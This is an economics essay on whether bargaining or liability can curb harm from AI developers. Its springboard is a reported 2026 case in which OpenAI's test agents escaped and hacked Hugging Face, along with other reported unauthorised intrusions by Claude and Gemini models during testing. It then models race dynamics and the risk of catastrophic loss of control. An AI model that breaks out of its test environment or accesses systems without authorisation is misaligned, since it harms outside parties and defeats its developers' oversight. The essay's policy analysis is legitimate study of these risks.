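Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York nonprofit, filed a complaint against OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 29 September, together with the law firm Gerstein Harrow. LASST had lost almost nothing compared with Hugging Face, but its founder, Tyler Whitmer, said it sued because Hugging Face, "the obvious potential plaintiff", was not acting, for what he called "structural reasons". *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) cites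 a CNBC report that the case appears to be the first public attempt to hold an AI developer liable for harm done by its rogue systems.

LASST relies on the California computer crime law and the new rule on autonomy, but it brings the case under a third statute, the state's Unfair Competition Law, which requires it to show an injury of its own. It claims the "dozens of hours" that its staff diverted from other projects to explain the break-in to officials, campaigners and ordinary people. In its complaint, LASST also accuses OpenAI of "externalizing the harms of its unsafe decision-making", as quoted by Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*. This is close to Pigou's objection to smoke, but the law gives LASST no way to sue for the whole of that harm, so its case about the safety of everyone's computers has to rest on the diverted staff time.

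LASST is seeking a court order and its legal fees, but not damages. The order would, among other things, bar OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" other people's computers without authorisation, whether directly or through its agents. The word "knowingly", which is also in the statute, would cause difficulty in the order too. If agents escaped again without anyone at OpenAI realising, the company could argue that it had not knowingly accessed anything and so had not disobeyed. LASST also requests a broader ban on unfair practices that threaten serious harm to the public. That ban might cover such an escape, but it is vaguer, so OpenAI would find it harder to know what it had to change.

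OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". There were no reports of a ruling by early December.

### How close it came to a Coasean bargain

By late July some of Coase's conditions were in place. There were two main parties, both knew who had caused the harm, and the chief executive of one could fly out to talk to the other. They had less organising to do than the nineteen students who faced a single controller in a laboratory experiment.

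But those conditions held only after the damage was done. Before the test, Hugging Face did not know it was at risk, and no one has shown that OpenAI did. The agents could have attacked another company instead, so to buy the right to run the test beforehand, OpenAI would have had to negotiate with practically everyone who has a computer on the internet. A payment made afterwards can compensate the victim and change how the next test is run, but it cannot prevent the harm from the first.

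The law was also unclear, which weakened Hugging Face's bargaining position. Suppose, for illustration, that it could prove losses of $10 million, that a trial would cost each side $4 million, and that it had a 30% chance of winning. Suing would then bring in $3 million on average and cost $4 million. OpenAI could work this out too and would have little reason to fear a suit. If the law were clear enough to give Hugging Face a 90% chance, suing would bring in $9 million on average for the same $4 million cost.

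| Chance that Hugging Face wins | What suing is worth to Hugging Face | What a suit costs OpenAI | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −$1m | $7m | No credible threat, so OpenAI can refuse to pay |
| 90% | +$5m | $13m | They settle for between $5m and $13m |

The harm and the two companies are the same in both rows. Coase's bargaining starts from a settled legal right, which Delangue did not have when he made his request. Hugging Face is also much smaller than OpenAI and would have found years in court harder to bear. Its size probably mattered less, though, because Nvidia valued it at almost $13 billion and it could have afforded lawyers.

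Delangue's request also differed from the payment in Coase's examples, where the farmer wants money for his own damaged crops. Delangue asked for records that anyone could study and computing power that a whole community could use, and the sum had no stated connection with what Hugging Face had lost. If OpenAI had agreed, much of the benefit would have gone to outsiders. This was more generous than a victim would be under Coase's theory, and possibly good publicity, but it also made the request easier to decline, because a company looks worse when it refuses to pay for damage it has caused than when it declines to fund a large research programme.

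By late September, OpenAI had slowed its development work and paused the release of a new model over security concerns, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*. Nobody paid it to do this, and no court ordered it to. Public embarrassment and the threat of new laws are likelier causes. The case therefore provides weak support for the idea that AI companies will solve such problems by bargaining. The companies talked and cooperated, but they apparently left the largest issue unsettled.

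### Other break-ins

OpenAI's agents had got into other people's systems before, and other developers' models have done so too. The LASST complaint also mentions an attack in May on RubyGems, which distributes software for the Ruby programming language, and intrusions into Australian government websites. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems in four cases during testing, and Google revealed that its Gemini models had hacked three companies in May, also during testing, according to LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*.

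With at least three developers involved, each could expect to be at fault next time. That might make them more willing to agree on common rules for testing, or more lenient with one another. But the victims named so far were mostly hosting services, public bodies and other outsiders, who have no uncontrolled agents of their own and nothing to offer developers in exchange for more care.

Victims also have to find out who harmed them before they can bargain or sue, and the law does not always help. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but LawAI thinks the Hugging Face breach probably did not qualify, because the law limits the term to such things as deaths and injuries, damage above $1 billion, or a material increase in the risk of a catastrophe. Even a required report could leave out the logs. Hugging Face learned who attacked it because OpenAI came forward,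 and a developer that expects to pay a lot of money if it does the same has a reason to keep quiet.

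## Does the answer change when developers earn no rents?

OpenAI and Hugging Face could both have afforded a settlement. But in a very competitive industry, companies may earn only just enough to make staying open worthwhile, so almost any bill for damages would force them to close. Within a few years of Coase's article, economists objected that if nobody earns a rent, the liability rule determines who survives, and bargaining cannot reverse the result because neither side has money to bargain with.

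Coase credits the economist Stanislaw Wellisz with the first discussion of rents and the theorem, in 1964. Medema and Zerbe report that Wellisz thought the theorem held only where a resource that could not move elsewhere, such as good farmland, earned a rent. Gerald Auten later put the objection more directly. When a polluter and its victim both work marginal land, which is too poor to earn anything beyond the cost of working it, the polluter closes if the law makes it pay for the damage, and otherwise the victim closes.

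### A victim can lose no more than its rent

Coase replied in *Notes on the Problem of Social Cost* (1988) that a company facing a loss larger than its rent can move to its next-best line of work and lose only the rent. It would therefore never pay more than its rent to stop the harm, and it would accept any payment above its rent to leave.

In the earlier example of two developers, a precaution would cost A $60 million and prevent a $100 million loss to B. A earns enough to stay in business throughout. The outcome depends on B's rent.

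| B's rent | If A is liable | If A is not liable |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | A spends 60 on the precaution to avoid paying 100 | B pays A between 60 and 100 to take the precaution |
| 40 | A pays B a little over 40 to leave | B leaves with nothing, because it won't spend 60 to keep 40 |

In the second row, B closes under either rule. This outcome leaves the most money in total, even if it looks harsh, because keeping B open would cost 60 in precautions, or 100 in damage, to preserve a business worth 40.

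A's own rent matters in the same way. If A earned only 30 and B earned 200, A would close if it were liable, rather than spend 60 on the precaution. If A were not liable, B would pay it a little over 30 to close, which is cheaper than paying for the precaution.

Coase applied the same reasoning to groups of ranchers and farmers. Each total below is the sum of the two groups' rents, minus the crop damage if both groups keep operating.

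| Ranchers' rent | Farmers' rent | Crop damage | Total if both stay | Total if only ranchers stay | Total if only farmers stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $100 | $50 | $150 | $100 | $100 |
| $100 | $25 | $50 | $75 | $100 | $25 |
| $25 | $100 | $50 | $75 | $25 | $100 |
| $40 | $30 | $50 | $20 | $40 | $30 |

In each row the two groups end up with the highest of the three totals, whoever is liable. The last row is the least obvious. Liable ranchers cannot afford $50 in damages out of a rent of $40, but they can pay the farmers a little over $30 to stop planting, which leaves no crops to damage. If the ranchers are not liable, the farmers can offer them at most $30 to leave. The ranchers refuse because they would lose $40 in rent, and the farmers leave anyway.

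That leaves Auten's case, where neither side earns any rent. Coase argued that the right to pollute would then add nothing to anyone's income, so its price would be zero, and someone who can get a right for free does not really lack it. "Liability and nonliability are interchangeable at will", he wrote. Medema and Zerbe instead say the harm would never have become an issue, because it would have driven the victim out as soon as it appeared.

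Coase's answer seems too quick. If A and B both earn nothing above their next-best option, A will leave the industry if a court makes it pay for the harm, and B will leave if the court doesn't. Nobody gains by spending money to reverse either outcome. Both have the same value in money, so the efficiency claim holds. But if A is the careless developer and B the careful one, the public would much rather A left.

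Coase also argued that a liability rule need not make anyone richer or poorer. If everyone knows in advance that ranchers must pay for damage, ranching land will be cheaper, and a rancher will save on the lease what he pays in damages. Coase made an exception for rights that nobody had thought of when they signed their contracts. Liability for AI agents that break into another company's servers probably falls under this exception, since early investors in OpenAI are unlikely to have negotiated a discount for it.

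### Newcomers who enter to be paid

Coase's reply covers companies already in business but works less well once new ones can enter. In the earlier case, where B's rent is 40 and A is liable, suppose A pays B 45 to leave. B's customers are still there, so a newcomer enters, expecting to earn the same 40, and also wants to be paid to leave. Two payments cost A 90, while the precaution would have cost 60. If A foresees this, it takes the precaution at the start.

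If A is not liable, B leaves and nobody replaces it, because a replacement would lose 100 to earn 40. So A takes the precaution only if it is liable, and the invariance claim fails. Liability is also inefficient here, because A spends 60 to protect a business worth 40.

Payments from a harmed company to the one harming it also attract newcomers. Suppose B's rent is 200 and those who harm it are not liable. Company C sets up a business that would earn only 5 but would cost B 100. B pays C 50 to close, which is ten times what C's business would have earned, though C must subtract the cost of setting up. Other companies notice and do the same, and four such payments use up B's entire rent. If B refuses to pay, C stays and does 100 of damage, and a second company like C wipes out the remaining 100. If C were liable, it would owe 100 and earn only 5, so it would never start the business.

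Economists argued about this for more than a decade, as Medema (2014) recounts in *The World(s) in the Model(s)*. Wellisz had warned that people could extort money by threatening to start a harmful business. David Bramhall and Edwin Mills argued in 1966 that even without bad intent, payments to polluters raise profits and draw more companies into the polluting industry, while charges drive companies out. Herbert Mohring and Hayden Boyd applied the idea to Coase's doctor and confectioner. If the law gives doctors a right to quiet, more rooms become usable as surgeries and more people practise medicine than if doctors had to buy quiet.

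The legal scholar Guido Calabresi had doubts of this kind in 1965 but later gave them up. In Calabresi (1968), *Transactions costs, resource allocation and liability rules*, a factory's smoke spoils farmers' wheat, and the farmers pay for a device to control it. At first this leaves too many factories and too few farms. But anyone who loses from the shortage of farm produce can pay farmers to grow more, and people keep making such deals until no further deal would help. Calabresi conceded that this argument was a tautology. He also assumed away the cost of excluding free riders, people who benefit from a deal without contributing to it. In the example of B and C, his argument would require B to bargain with everyone who might ever set up next door.

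Medema describes how H. E. Frech proposed a way to resolve the disagreement in 1979. Most of the critics had assumed a rule that covers any polluter or any victim, including later arrivals, while most of the defenders had assumed an exclusive property right, like the ownership of a field. A newcomer benefits from a general rule simply by arriving, but it has to buy a property right from an existing owner, at a price that already includes whatever the right will earn.

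Holderness (1989), in *The Assignment of Rights, Entry Effects, and the Allocation of Resources*, distinguished open classes of people, which anyone can join, from closed classes, such as landowners, which a person can join only by buying a place from a current member. According to Medema and Zerbe, he showed that the invariance claim holds for closed classes but not for open ones.

Suppose that, in the developers' example, B can operate only with a licence, the government has issued a fixed number, and only licence-holders can claim against A. A buys B's licence for 45 and leaves it unused. A newcomer would have to buy a licence from another holder, at a price that includes whatever A might pay for it. The newcomer therefore can't profit by entering just to be paid, and the outcome is again the same under either rule.

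Medema thinks Frech's solution needs qualifying. In Coase's own cases the harm was isolated, such as one rancher's cattle trampling one farmer's crops, so a payment between them did not raise profits across the industry and attract new entrants. Medema and Zerbe also argue that a right which outsiders can acquire for free is not fully defined, and that the theorem never applied to such rights. They conclude that entry affects how relevant the theorem is, not whether it is correct. Douglas Allen (2015) similarly answered two newer criticisms of the theorem by arguing that both used an inadequate definition of transaction costs. These defences preserve the theorem, but they make it little use to policymakers in an industry that anyone can enter.

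Another difficulty is that a company often has to invest before it knows who its neighbours will be. In *Coming to the Nuisance*, Pitchford and Snyder modelled a first arrival that cannot bargain over its investment with a newcomer it has yet to meet, and found that the allocation of rights then affects welfare. A developer that builds a data centre this year likewise cannot bargain over it with developers founded next year.

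Frontier AI is legally an open class, because a company can train a model without buying a place from OpenAI or Google. Extortion by developers at the very top still seems unlikely. Garicano and Saa-Requejo's *Three theses on AI value capture* cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the cost of training a frontier model has grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and nobody would take on that cost just to be paid to stop. Extortion is a more realistic danger among smaller developers, who can build a nearly as capable model for a fraction of the price and could do other developers nearly as much damage.

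Liability would burden those same smaller developers most. If every developer had to spend 60 a year on precautions, those with rents below 60 would eventually close. In an industry closed to new developers, they would also close without liability, because the victims would buy them out for less than 60 each. In an open industry, new small developers would take their places, and the victims would soon stop paying.

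Rents do not matter when every company in an industry does harm that falls equally on all of them. Medema and Zerbe note that such harm has the same effect as a rise in the price of a raw material. Costs go up for everyone, output falls, and the market price rises until the remaining companies can cover their costs. Developers in a race, each endangering all the others, come fairly close to this case. But the price can rise only if no competitor escapes the cost. A developer in a country where the victims could not enforce a judgment would keep its prices down and take customers from the developers that paid.

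### A seller that already sells too little

Liability creates a different problem when companies earn large rents. The economist James Buchanan pointed out in 1969 that a company with market power keeps its price high by selling less than a competitive industry would. If the law charges it for the harm each sale does, it will sell even less, and the loss to its customers may be greater than the harm avoided.

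Suppose a single developer sells a subscription that costs it $4 to supply. Nobody would buy at $16, and each dollar off that price brings in another million subscribers. The developer's profit is highest at a price of $10, with 6 million subscribers. Each subscription also does $3 of harm to other people, so its full cost is $7. At a price of $7, 9 million people would subscribe, so the developer sells too few subscriptions even after counting the harm.

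If the law makes the developer pay the $3, its most profitable price rises to $11.50 and it keeps 4.5 million subscribers. The harm falls by $4.5 million. But the lost subscriptions were worth about $10.1 million more to customers than they cost to supply, so society is $5.6 million worse off. With these numbers, charging for the harm benefits society only if the harm exceeds $8 per subscription.

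In theory, the customers could pay the developer to sell more. Calabresi used monopoly as an example of a problem that costless bargaining would cure, but added that customers could not make such a deal in practice, because those who refused to contribute would benefit anyway.

Buchanan's argument applies to harm that grows with sales, such as bad advice to users. It has much less force when the harm comes from a reckless test or a rushed release. A $100 million bill for one break-in is the same however many subscriptions the developer sells, so it does not change the most profitable price. The argument also weakens as the harm gets larger, because the possibility of more expensive subscriptions is no reason to hesitate to discourage a serious risk of catastrophe.

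### Where the profits are now

Narayanan and Kapur write in *Up the Stack* that three companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have managed to stay at the frontier. Garicano and Saa-Requejo observe that Meta and xAI were struggling to keep up in 2026 despite almost unlimited resources.

Frontier AI developers have not made easy money so far, even though there are so few of them. Anthropic took in $4.8 billion in the first quarter of 2026. It told investors to expect $10.9 billion in the second, with its first operating profit, of around $559 million. That would be about five cents on each dollar of revenue, and the company expected to return to losses later in the year. Garicano and Saa-Requejo report these figures along with the Wall Street Journal's warning that it was unclear how Anthropic had counted its revenues and costs. OpenAI earns most of its revenue from ChatGPT and relies less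 on selling other companies access to its models.

Developers put much of the money into the next model. A developer that stopped investing would make large profits for a few months and then fall behind. Garicano and Saa-Requejo compare this to the British company EMI, which invented the CT scanner in the early 1970s and spent what it earned on staying ahead. Its chief engineer won a Nobel Prize in 1979, but by 1980 the company had to be rescued.

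### Will prices fall to cost?

Narayanan and Kapur expect the price of using a model to fall towards the cost of running it, based on a standard result called the Bertrand paradox. If two companies sell the same product and it costs each of them $2 to make, neither can charge $10, because the other would charge $9 and take all the customers. They would keep undercutting each other until the price reached $2. Narayanan and Kapur think AI models meet the conditions for this result unusually well, because the leading models perform alike, their developers have similar costs, and a customer can switch between them by changing a setting.

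Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, put further downward pressure on prices. MiniMax M2.5, then the most used Chinese model, cost $1.15 per million tokens of output (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word), when Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cost $25. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) reports that open-weight developers consistently match the frontier of six months earlier at a fraction of the training cost. Goldstein and Salib expect this to continue, because training methods keep improving and each further gain at the frontier takes much more computing power than the last.

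Thin margins would make it very hard for investors to recover what they are putting in. Narayanan and Kapur cite projections of $4 trillion to $8 trillion in spending on AI infrastructure by the early 2030s. They calculate that to earn that back over five years at a net margin of 5%, the industry would need $16 trillion to $32 trillion of revenue a year. The higher figure is a quarter of the world's present output.

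Goldstein and Salib were responding to scholars, including Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman, who think AI may be a natural monopoly, an industry that one company can serve more cheaply than several. Training is expensive and answering a question is cheap, so the company with the most customers has the lowest cost per customer. More users may also bring more data, which makes the model better and attracts more users. Goldstein and Salib reply that developers now improve models mainly by having them practise on problems in virtual environments, so data from users matters less than it did.

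The leaders may still keep an advantage. Garicano and Saa-Requejo doubt that they will, but allow that learning from use could help them in coding, as it helped Google in search. They call a model that improves itself the extreme case. The followers may also not be keeping pace. In a comment on the essay, a co-author of a plan for a European "CERN for AI" said that Chinese open models appeared to be falling further behind, citing a May 2026 US government evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. This newer evidence probably deserves more weight than Goldstein and Salib's six-month estimate, which draws on a 2024 article.

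A developer could also keep its customers without keeping a technical lead. Narayanan and Kapur expect developers to escape the price war by selling products and services that are hard to leave. One example is the "digital worker", an agent that sits in every team and gradually absorbs what the organisation knows. A company could replace the underlying model in an afternoon, but it would be harder to replace an agent that has accumulated this knowledge. Business software companies have earned gross margins of 75% or more for decades with weaker ways of keeping customers.

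The price gap is evidence against the strongest version of the view that prices fall to cost. Claude costs about 22 times as much as MiniMax, yet Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in a quarter. If customers saw the two as the same product, nobody would pay the higher price. Cheap models limit what the leaders can charge for easy work, but many buyers evidently think the leaders' models are worth the extra money.

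Several developers are also unlikely to keep selling at cost. Goldstein and Salib explain natural monopoly with two ping-pong ball factories that have to sell each ball for what it costs to make one more, so neither recovers the cost of its building. Two developers that have each spent $10 billion on training would have the same problem. One would eventually give up, and the survivor could raise its prices, but only until customers preferred an open-weight model. The most likely outcome may be that a few leading developers earn decent rents on demanding work and almost none on routine work, but the industry is changing too fast for anyone to be confident.

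### Losses today and a prize tomorrow

A developer's current profit is a poor guide to its rent in Coase's sense, because a company can lose money every year while competing for a very large rent. Suppose B will lose 20 this year but has a 10% chance of winning a market position worth 3,000. That chance is worth 300 on average, so B is worth 280 to its owners. B will stay in business, and it has good reason to pay A 60 to prevent a loss of 100.

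But B needs 60 in cash and has to get it from investors. If they doubt B's prospects and will not lend, B cannot pay for the precaution and A does not take it. If A were liable, A would take it. Who is liable then matters a great deal, even though B's expected rent is large. In Medema's (2020) statement of the theorem, efficiency requires only rational parties and costless bargaining, but invariance also requires that a shortage of wealth not prevent people from acting on what a thing is worth to them.

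Profit can also overstate rent. A developer that makes $5 billion on $100 billion of invested money may be earning less than its owners could get elsewhere, in which case its rent is negative and they will not invest again. But they cannot recover the money already spent on training a model. If the model brings in $3 billion a year more than it costs to run, a damages bill of $2 billion will not make its owner switch it off, though it may mean that nobody funds the next one. Liability could therefore reduce the number of frontier developers slowly, with each one that drops out continuing to sell an ageing model for a year or two.

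The table sets out what each kind of market would allow a developer to do.

| Market | Paying damages | Funding precautions | Making side payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices fall to cost | Small awards only | Only if competitors bear the same cost or customers pay extra | Very little to offer |
| A few developers keep a lasting lead | Large awards, out of profit | Affordable, even if competitors spend nothing | Plenty to offer, but other leaders want more to slow down |
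| Losses now, with a large prize expected | As long as investors keep paying | Affordable, but in competition with the next training run | Shares or computing power more easily than cash |

Goldstein and Salib sketch a future in which AI companies earn very thin margins on huge revenues, and so make profits that would look large today. A 2% margin on $2 trillion in revenue is $40 billion, which would cover the damage from many break-ins like the one at Hugging Face, though not from a catastrophe. But investors might need all of that $40 billion as a return on their money, in which case a large damages award would still drive some of them away.

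Other companies in the industry may earn large rents even if developers don't. Garicano and Saa-Requejo think the rents are going to the suppliers of computing power, above all Nvidia, the chip manufacturer TSMC and the makers of memory. These suppliers might be better able to pay victims, but they have much less control over how a developer tests its models.

Followers also limit what the leaders can pay each other to slow down. Suppose A and B are six months ahead of an open-weight developer, and each earns a rent of 100 because of that lead. If both pause for six months, the follower catches up and both rents disappear. If only A pauses, it will want at least 100 to replace its rent, which is everything B earns. B could still afford the deal if A's pause brought it new customers or if investors lent it the money. Otherwise, the leaders would have to include the follower in the agreement.

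## How much risk does competition for the lead add?

A developer that earns little today may still expect to earn a fortune if it is ahead in a few years, which gives it and its rivals a reason to hurry. Attempts to model the danger of such a race go back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013, published in a journal in 2016). In its model, a team's score is its skill minus the precautions it takes. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI, and the chance of disaster rises as that team's precautions fall. A less skilled team can therefore win by taking fewer precautions.

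Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, estimated how much of the excess speed comes from the hazard externality, the danger each developer imposes on its rivals, and how much comes from the contest for the lead. On Gan's assumptions, the contest accounts for about two-thirds of the extra risk if catastrophe is very likely, and a little under half if it is less likely.

### What each developer chooses

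The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins with an AI system that can automate machine learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer uses 5% of its computing power for safety research. It also chooses a share for capability research, which produces stronger models, and keeps that share fixed throughout the period. The rest goes to serving customers.

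Gan's model has a pace he calls full speed, in which capability research gets 50% of the computing power and the takeoff takes 18 months. Cutting that share to 25% lengthens the takeoff only to about 22 months. Computing power doubles every six months in the model, so a slower developer does more of its research when more computing power is available.

The catastrophe is a loss of control over an AI system or a similarly disastrous failure. Delay makes it less likely by giving safety researchers longer to learn before each new level of capability. In the model, a year of their work cuts all later danger by almost two-thirds. But delay also means living longer with each dangerous AI model. Gan calls the net benefit the value of a month, V, and measures it as the fall in cumulative hazard, which is the monthly danger added up over the whole period. At full speed V is 8.3%, so one more month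 of delay by every developer would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 73%.

A catastrophe at any one developer destroys what all of them have at stake. If they avoid one, each keeps a business worth B, and one of them also wins a commercial prize, Π. Gan sets the prize at three times the value of a business, so if each business is worth $100 billion, the prize is $300 billion. A developer's expected payoff is

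(probability of no catastrophe) × (discount for the wait) × (B + its chance of winning × Π).

Arriving first helps a developer win but does not guarantee it, because customers can switch to a later model. A one-year head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by 2.5. Against two evenly matched rivals, that lead raises its chance of winning from 33% to 55%.

### Is one more month worth it?

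| Symbol | Meaning | Value in Gan's main case |
|---|---|---|
| N | Number of developers | 3 |
| r | Discount rate, the share of its payoff that a developer loses by arriving a month later | 0.25% a month |
| κ | Contest sensitivity, or how strongly a month's head start improves the odds of winning | 0.075 a month |
| π | The prize's share of everything the developers could win, Π/(Π + NB) | 0.5 |
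| V | Value of a month, the cumulative hazard that a month of delay saves | 8.3% at full speed |

If a common rule made all three developers arrive a month later, their order of arrival would stay the same, and so would each one's chance of winning. The industry would lose r from the delay and gain V from the lower hazard, so the delay is worthwhile if V is at least r (0.25%).

A developer deciding alone saves only V/N by waiting, because its own research accounts for one Nth of the industry's hazard. It still loses r, and it also becomes less likely to win the contest. If it falls a month behind two level rivals, its chance of winning drops by about 1.7 percentage points, which is worth $5 billion on a $300 billion prize. This loss is 2.5% of the $200 billion it expected before the delay if all went well, which consisted of its own $100 billion business and a one-third chance of the prize.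 In general, this loss is κ(N−1)π/N.

The developer accepts the month only if V/N is at least r + κ(N−1)π/N. Multiplying both sides by N gives

V ≥ Nr + κ(N−1)π.

With Gan's numbers, the right-hand side is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month, which is 33 times the threshold under a common rule. The hazard externality, (N−1)r, accounts for 0.5 percentage points of the difference, and the contest, κ(N−1)π, accounts for the other 7.5.

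### The effect on the risk of catastrophe

Developers keep adding research until V reaches their threshold. Gan calculated where they stop when both forces operate, when one is missing, and under a common rule. Gan removed the contest by awarding the prize by lottery, and removed the hazard externality by having each developer count all the danger its own research adds, as it might if it had to compensate its rivals in full.

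| Case | Threshold for a month of delay | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No hazard externality | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| No contest | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Competition adds 69 percentage points to the risk in this scenario. The share attributed to the contest depends on whether the contest or the hazard externality is removed first. Removing the contest first eliminates 63 points, or 91% of the increase. Removing the hazard externality first eliminates 42 points, which leaves 27, or 39%, attributable to the contest. The shares differ because each effect makes the other worse. A developer that ignores two-thirds of the danger it creates will take three times as much risk for the same improvement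 in its odds. Gan averages the two shares and attributes 65% of the increase to the contest.

Perhaps no government could enforce a 69-month takeoff. If the common rule can delay arrival by at most 12 months, the best research share is 7.7% and the risk of disaster is 47%, which would still be a large improvement.

Gan repeated the comparison with a 25% probability of catastrophe at full speed. The common rule lowers the risk to about 4%, so competition adds 21 percentage points. The racing threshold falls to 1.7% a month, because each month of delay saves less when the danger is lower, and a much weaker contest is enough to explain why developers would race at the same speed. Removing only the contest lowers the risk to roughly 10%, and removing only the hazard externality lowers it to roughly 8%. On average, the contest now accounts for 44% of the gap and the hazard externality for the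 other 56%.

### Scenario inputs

None of these probabilities is an estimate of the real risk. Gan took the 18 months, the 75% and the three companies from a worked example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026). The project was "highly uncertain" about how fast a takeoff would be and how hard AI would be to control, and offered the numbers "for the sake of example". The 25% comes from a forecasting group's 2022 estimate of the chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2100. Surveys of AI researchers give lower medians of 5% to 10%, but they did not ask specifically about a full-speed takeoff, which should be more dangerous than the average future.

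The contest's strength is also assumed, because nobody has measured how much a month's lead improves a developer's chance of dominating the market. Gan assumed that racing developers put half their computing power into capability research, then solved for the value of κ that would make them do so. The 7.5 points are therefore the remainder that the discount rate and the hazard externality could not explain. If the full-speed risk is below about 12%, those two forces alone push developers past 50%, leaving nothing for the contest to explain. Someone who accepts the survey medians therefore has no basis in this model for blaming the contest.

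Leads may also be worth less than Gan supposes, because customers can easily switch models. If a lead mattered half as much as in the main case, racing developers would put 8% of their computing power into capability research and the risk would be 49%, compared with 81% if a lead mattered twice as much.

The benefit of slowing down depends on safety research working. Gan based the research's effectiveness on the AI Futures Project's guess that strict risk limits could cut the risk from 75% to 40%, and treated that cut as the result of a 12-month pause. If safety researchers learned nothing during a delay, each extra month would only prolong the danger, and even a common rule would not slow anyone down. If safety research does work, the finding that racing developers move too fast seems fairly solid, since it holds in every case Gan reports. The exact split between the two causes is much less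 solid.

Requiring more safety work does not by itself end the race. When Gan raised every developer's safety share from 5% to 25%, racing developers put all their remaining computing power into capability research. The risk fell from 75% to 54%, but under a common rule with the same safety share it was 4%. Safer models made speed less risky, so the developers gave up some of the added safety to go faster. For this reason, Gan also doubts that the safety audits in the White House accord of September 2026 will slow anyone down.

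### Two, three and four developers

More competitors make each developer race harder in the main version of the model.

| Developers | Threshold for a month of delay | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

Each new developer adds a rival for the prize and reduces the share of the danger that each of the others counts as its own. With only one developer, the formula for racing gives the same threshold as a common rule, because a monopolist has nobody to beat and bears all of the industry's loss.

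The figure for four developers is probably too high, because Gan leaves income from customers out of the payoff. In the last row, 95% of the computing power goes to capability research and 5% to safety, which leaves none for customers. Real developers need revenue and investors, but a developer in the model can stop selling anything for 15 months without lowering its payoff.

These results also assume that, at any given speed, four developers are no more dangerous than two. Gan tried the opposite assumption, that each additional developer adds its own full amount of danger. Each developer may then slow down as others join, because the share of its own risk that it takes into account no longer shrinks. Total risk still rose with each added developer, up to the five Gan tested, because there were more sources of danger.

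*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion in a different way. In its model, firms compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides its limited resources between speed, which makes it more likely to build AGI first, and safety, which makes a disaster less likely if it does. The industry's total resources are fixed, so each new entrant leaves less for the others. As the number of firms grows, each devotes a larger share of its resources to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and with a higher chance of catastrophe.

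Which model fits better depends on where a new developer gets its computing power. If the supply of advanced chips is fixed, the assumption of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues is more accurate. Gan's assumption is more accurate if the newcomer builds data centres that nobody else would have built.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical number of firms above which AGI has a negative expected value even for the firms racing to build it. They keep racing because they would suffer from a rival's catastrophe anyway. Suppose a successful AGI is worth 100 to the winner and nothing to anyone else, and a catastrophe costs every firm 100. If the chance of catastrophe is 60% whoever wins, winning is worth 40 minus 60, or −20. A firm that stays out expects −60, but as one of five equal firms in the race it would expect −52, so it joins. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic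 Risk* (2025) derives the same kind of race from a different model, and calls the conditions that produce it the "suicide region".

Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on the number of firms. With few firms, more resources can make AGI safer, because each firm can put more into both speed and safety. Above the critical number, they raise the risk. Dziuda, quoted by UChicago Harris (2026), says the best approach may be to limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain.

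In the simplest version of the model by Armstrong and colleagues, no team knows its own skill or its rivals' skill, and adding teams also increases the danger. If each team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and dropping all precautions can just make up for the largest possible gap in skill, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams, 67% with three and 75% with four. But adding teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own skill and skill matters much more than cutting corners. In that case, only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

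### When one developer slows down alone

Gan tested whether one developer's restraint would spread by cutting its research share to 0.06%, the level under a common rule, and letting the other two developers respond. They cut their shares too, but only from 50% to 35%. The risk fell from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction that a common rule achieves. Most of that drop came from the first developer's own restraint, since the risk would have fallen to about 61% even if its rivals had not responded.

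With a business worth $100 billion and a prize of $300 billion, Gan's formulas give these approximate payoffs.

| What the developers do | Probability of catastrophe | Expected payoff of the first developer | Expected payoff of each of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three race | 75% | $48 billion | $48 billion |
| The first slows down alone | 57% | $38 billion | $102 billion |
| All three follow a common rule | 6% | $158 billion | $158 billion |

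The cautious developer reaches the end of the takeoff about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize falls from one in three to about one in 80. Its caution makes the world safer but reduces its own expected payoff by a fifth, while its rivals' expected payoffs more than double. All three would do far better under a common rule. A promise to slow down together would not hold, because at the slower pace each developer could gain by speeding up again.

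Smaller steps do not help much more. If one developer cuts its share to 10%, the others cut theirs to 46% and the risk falls to 68%. A rule limiting every developer to 10% would lower the risk to 52%.

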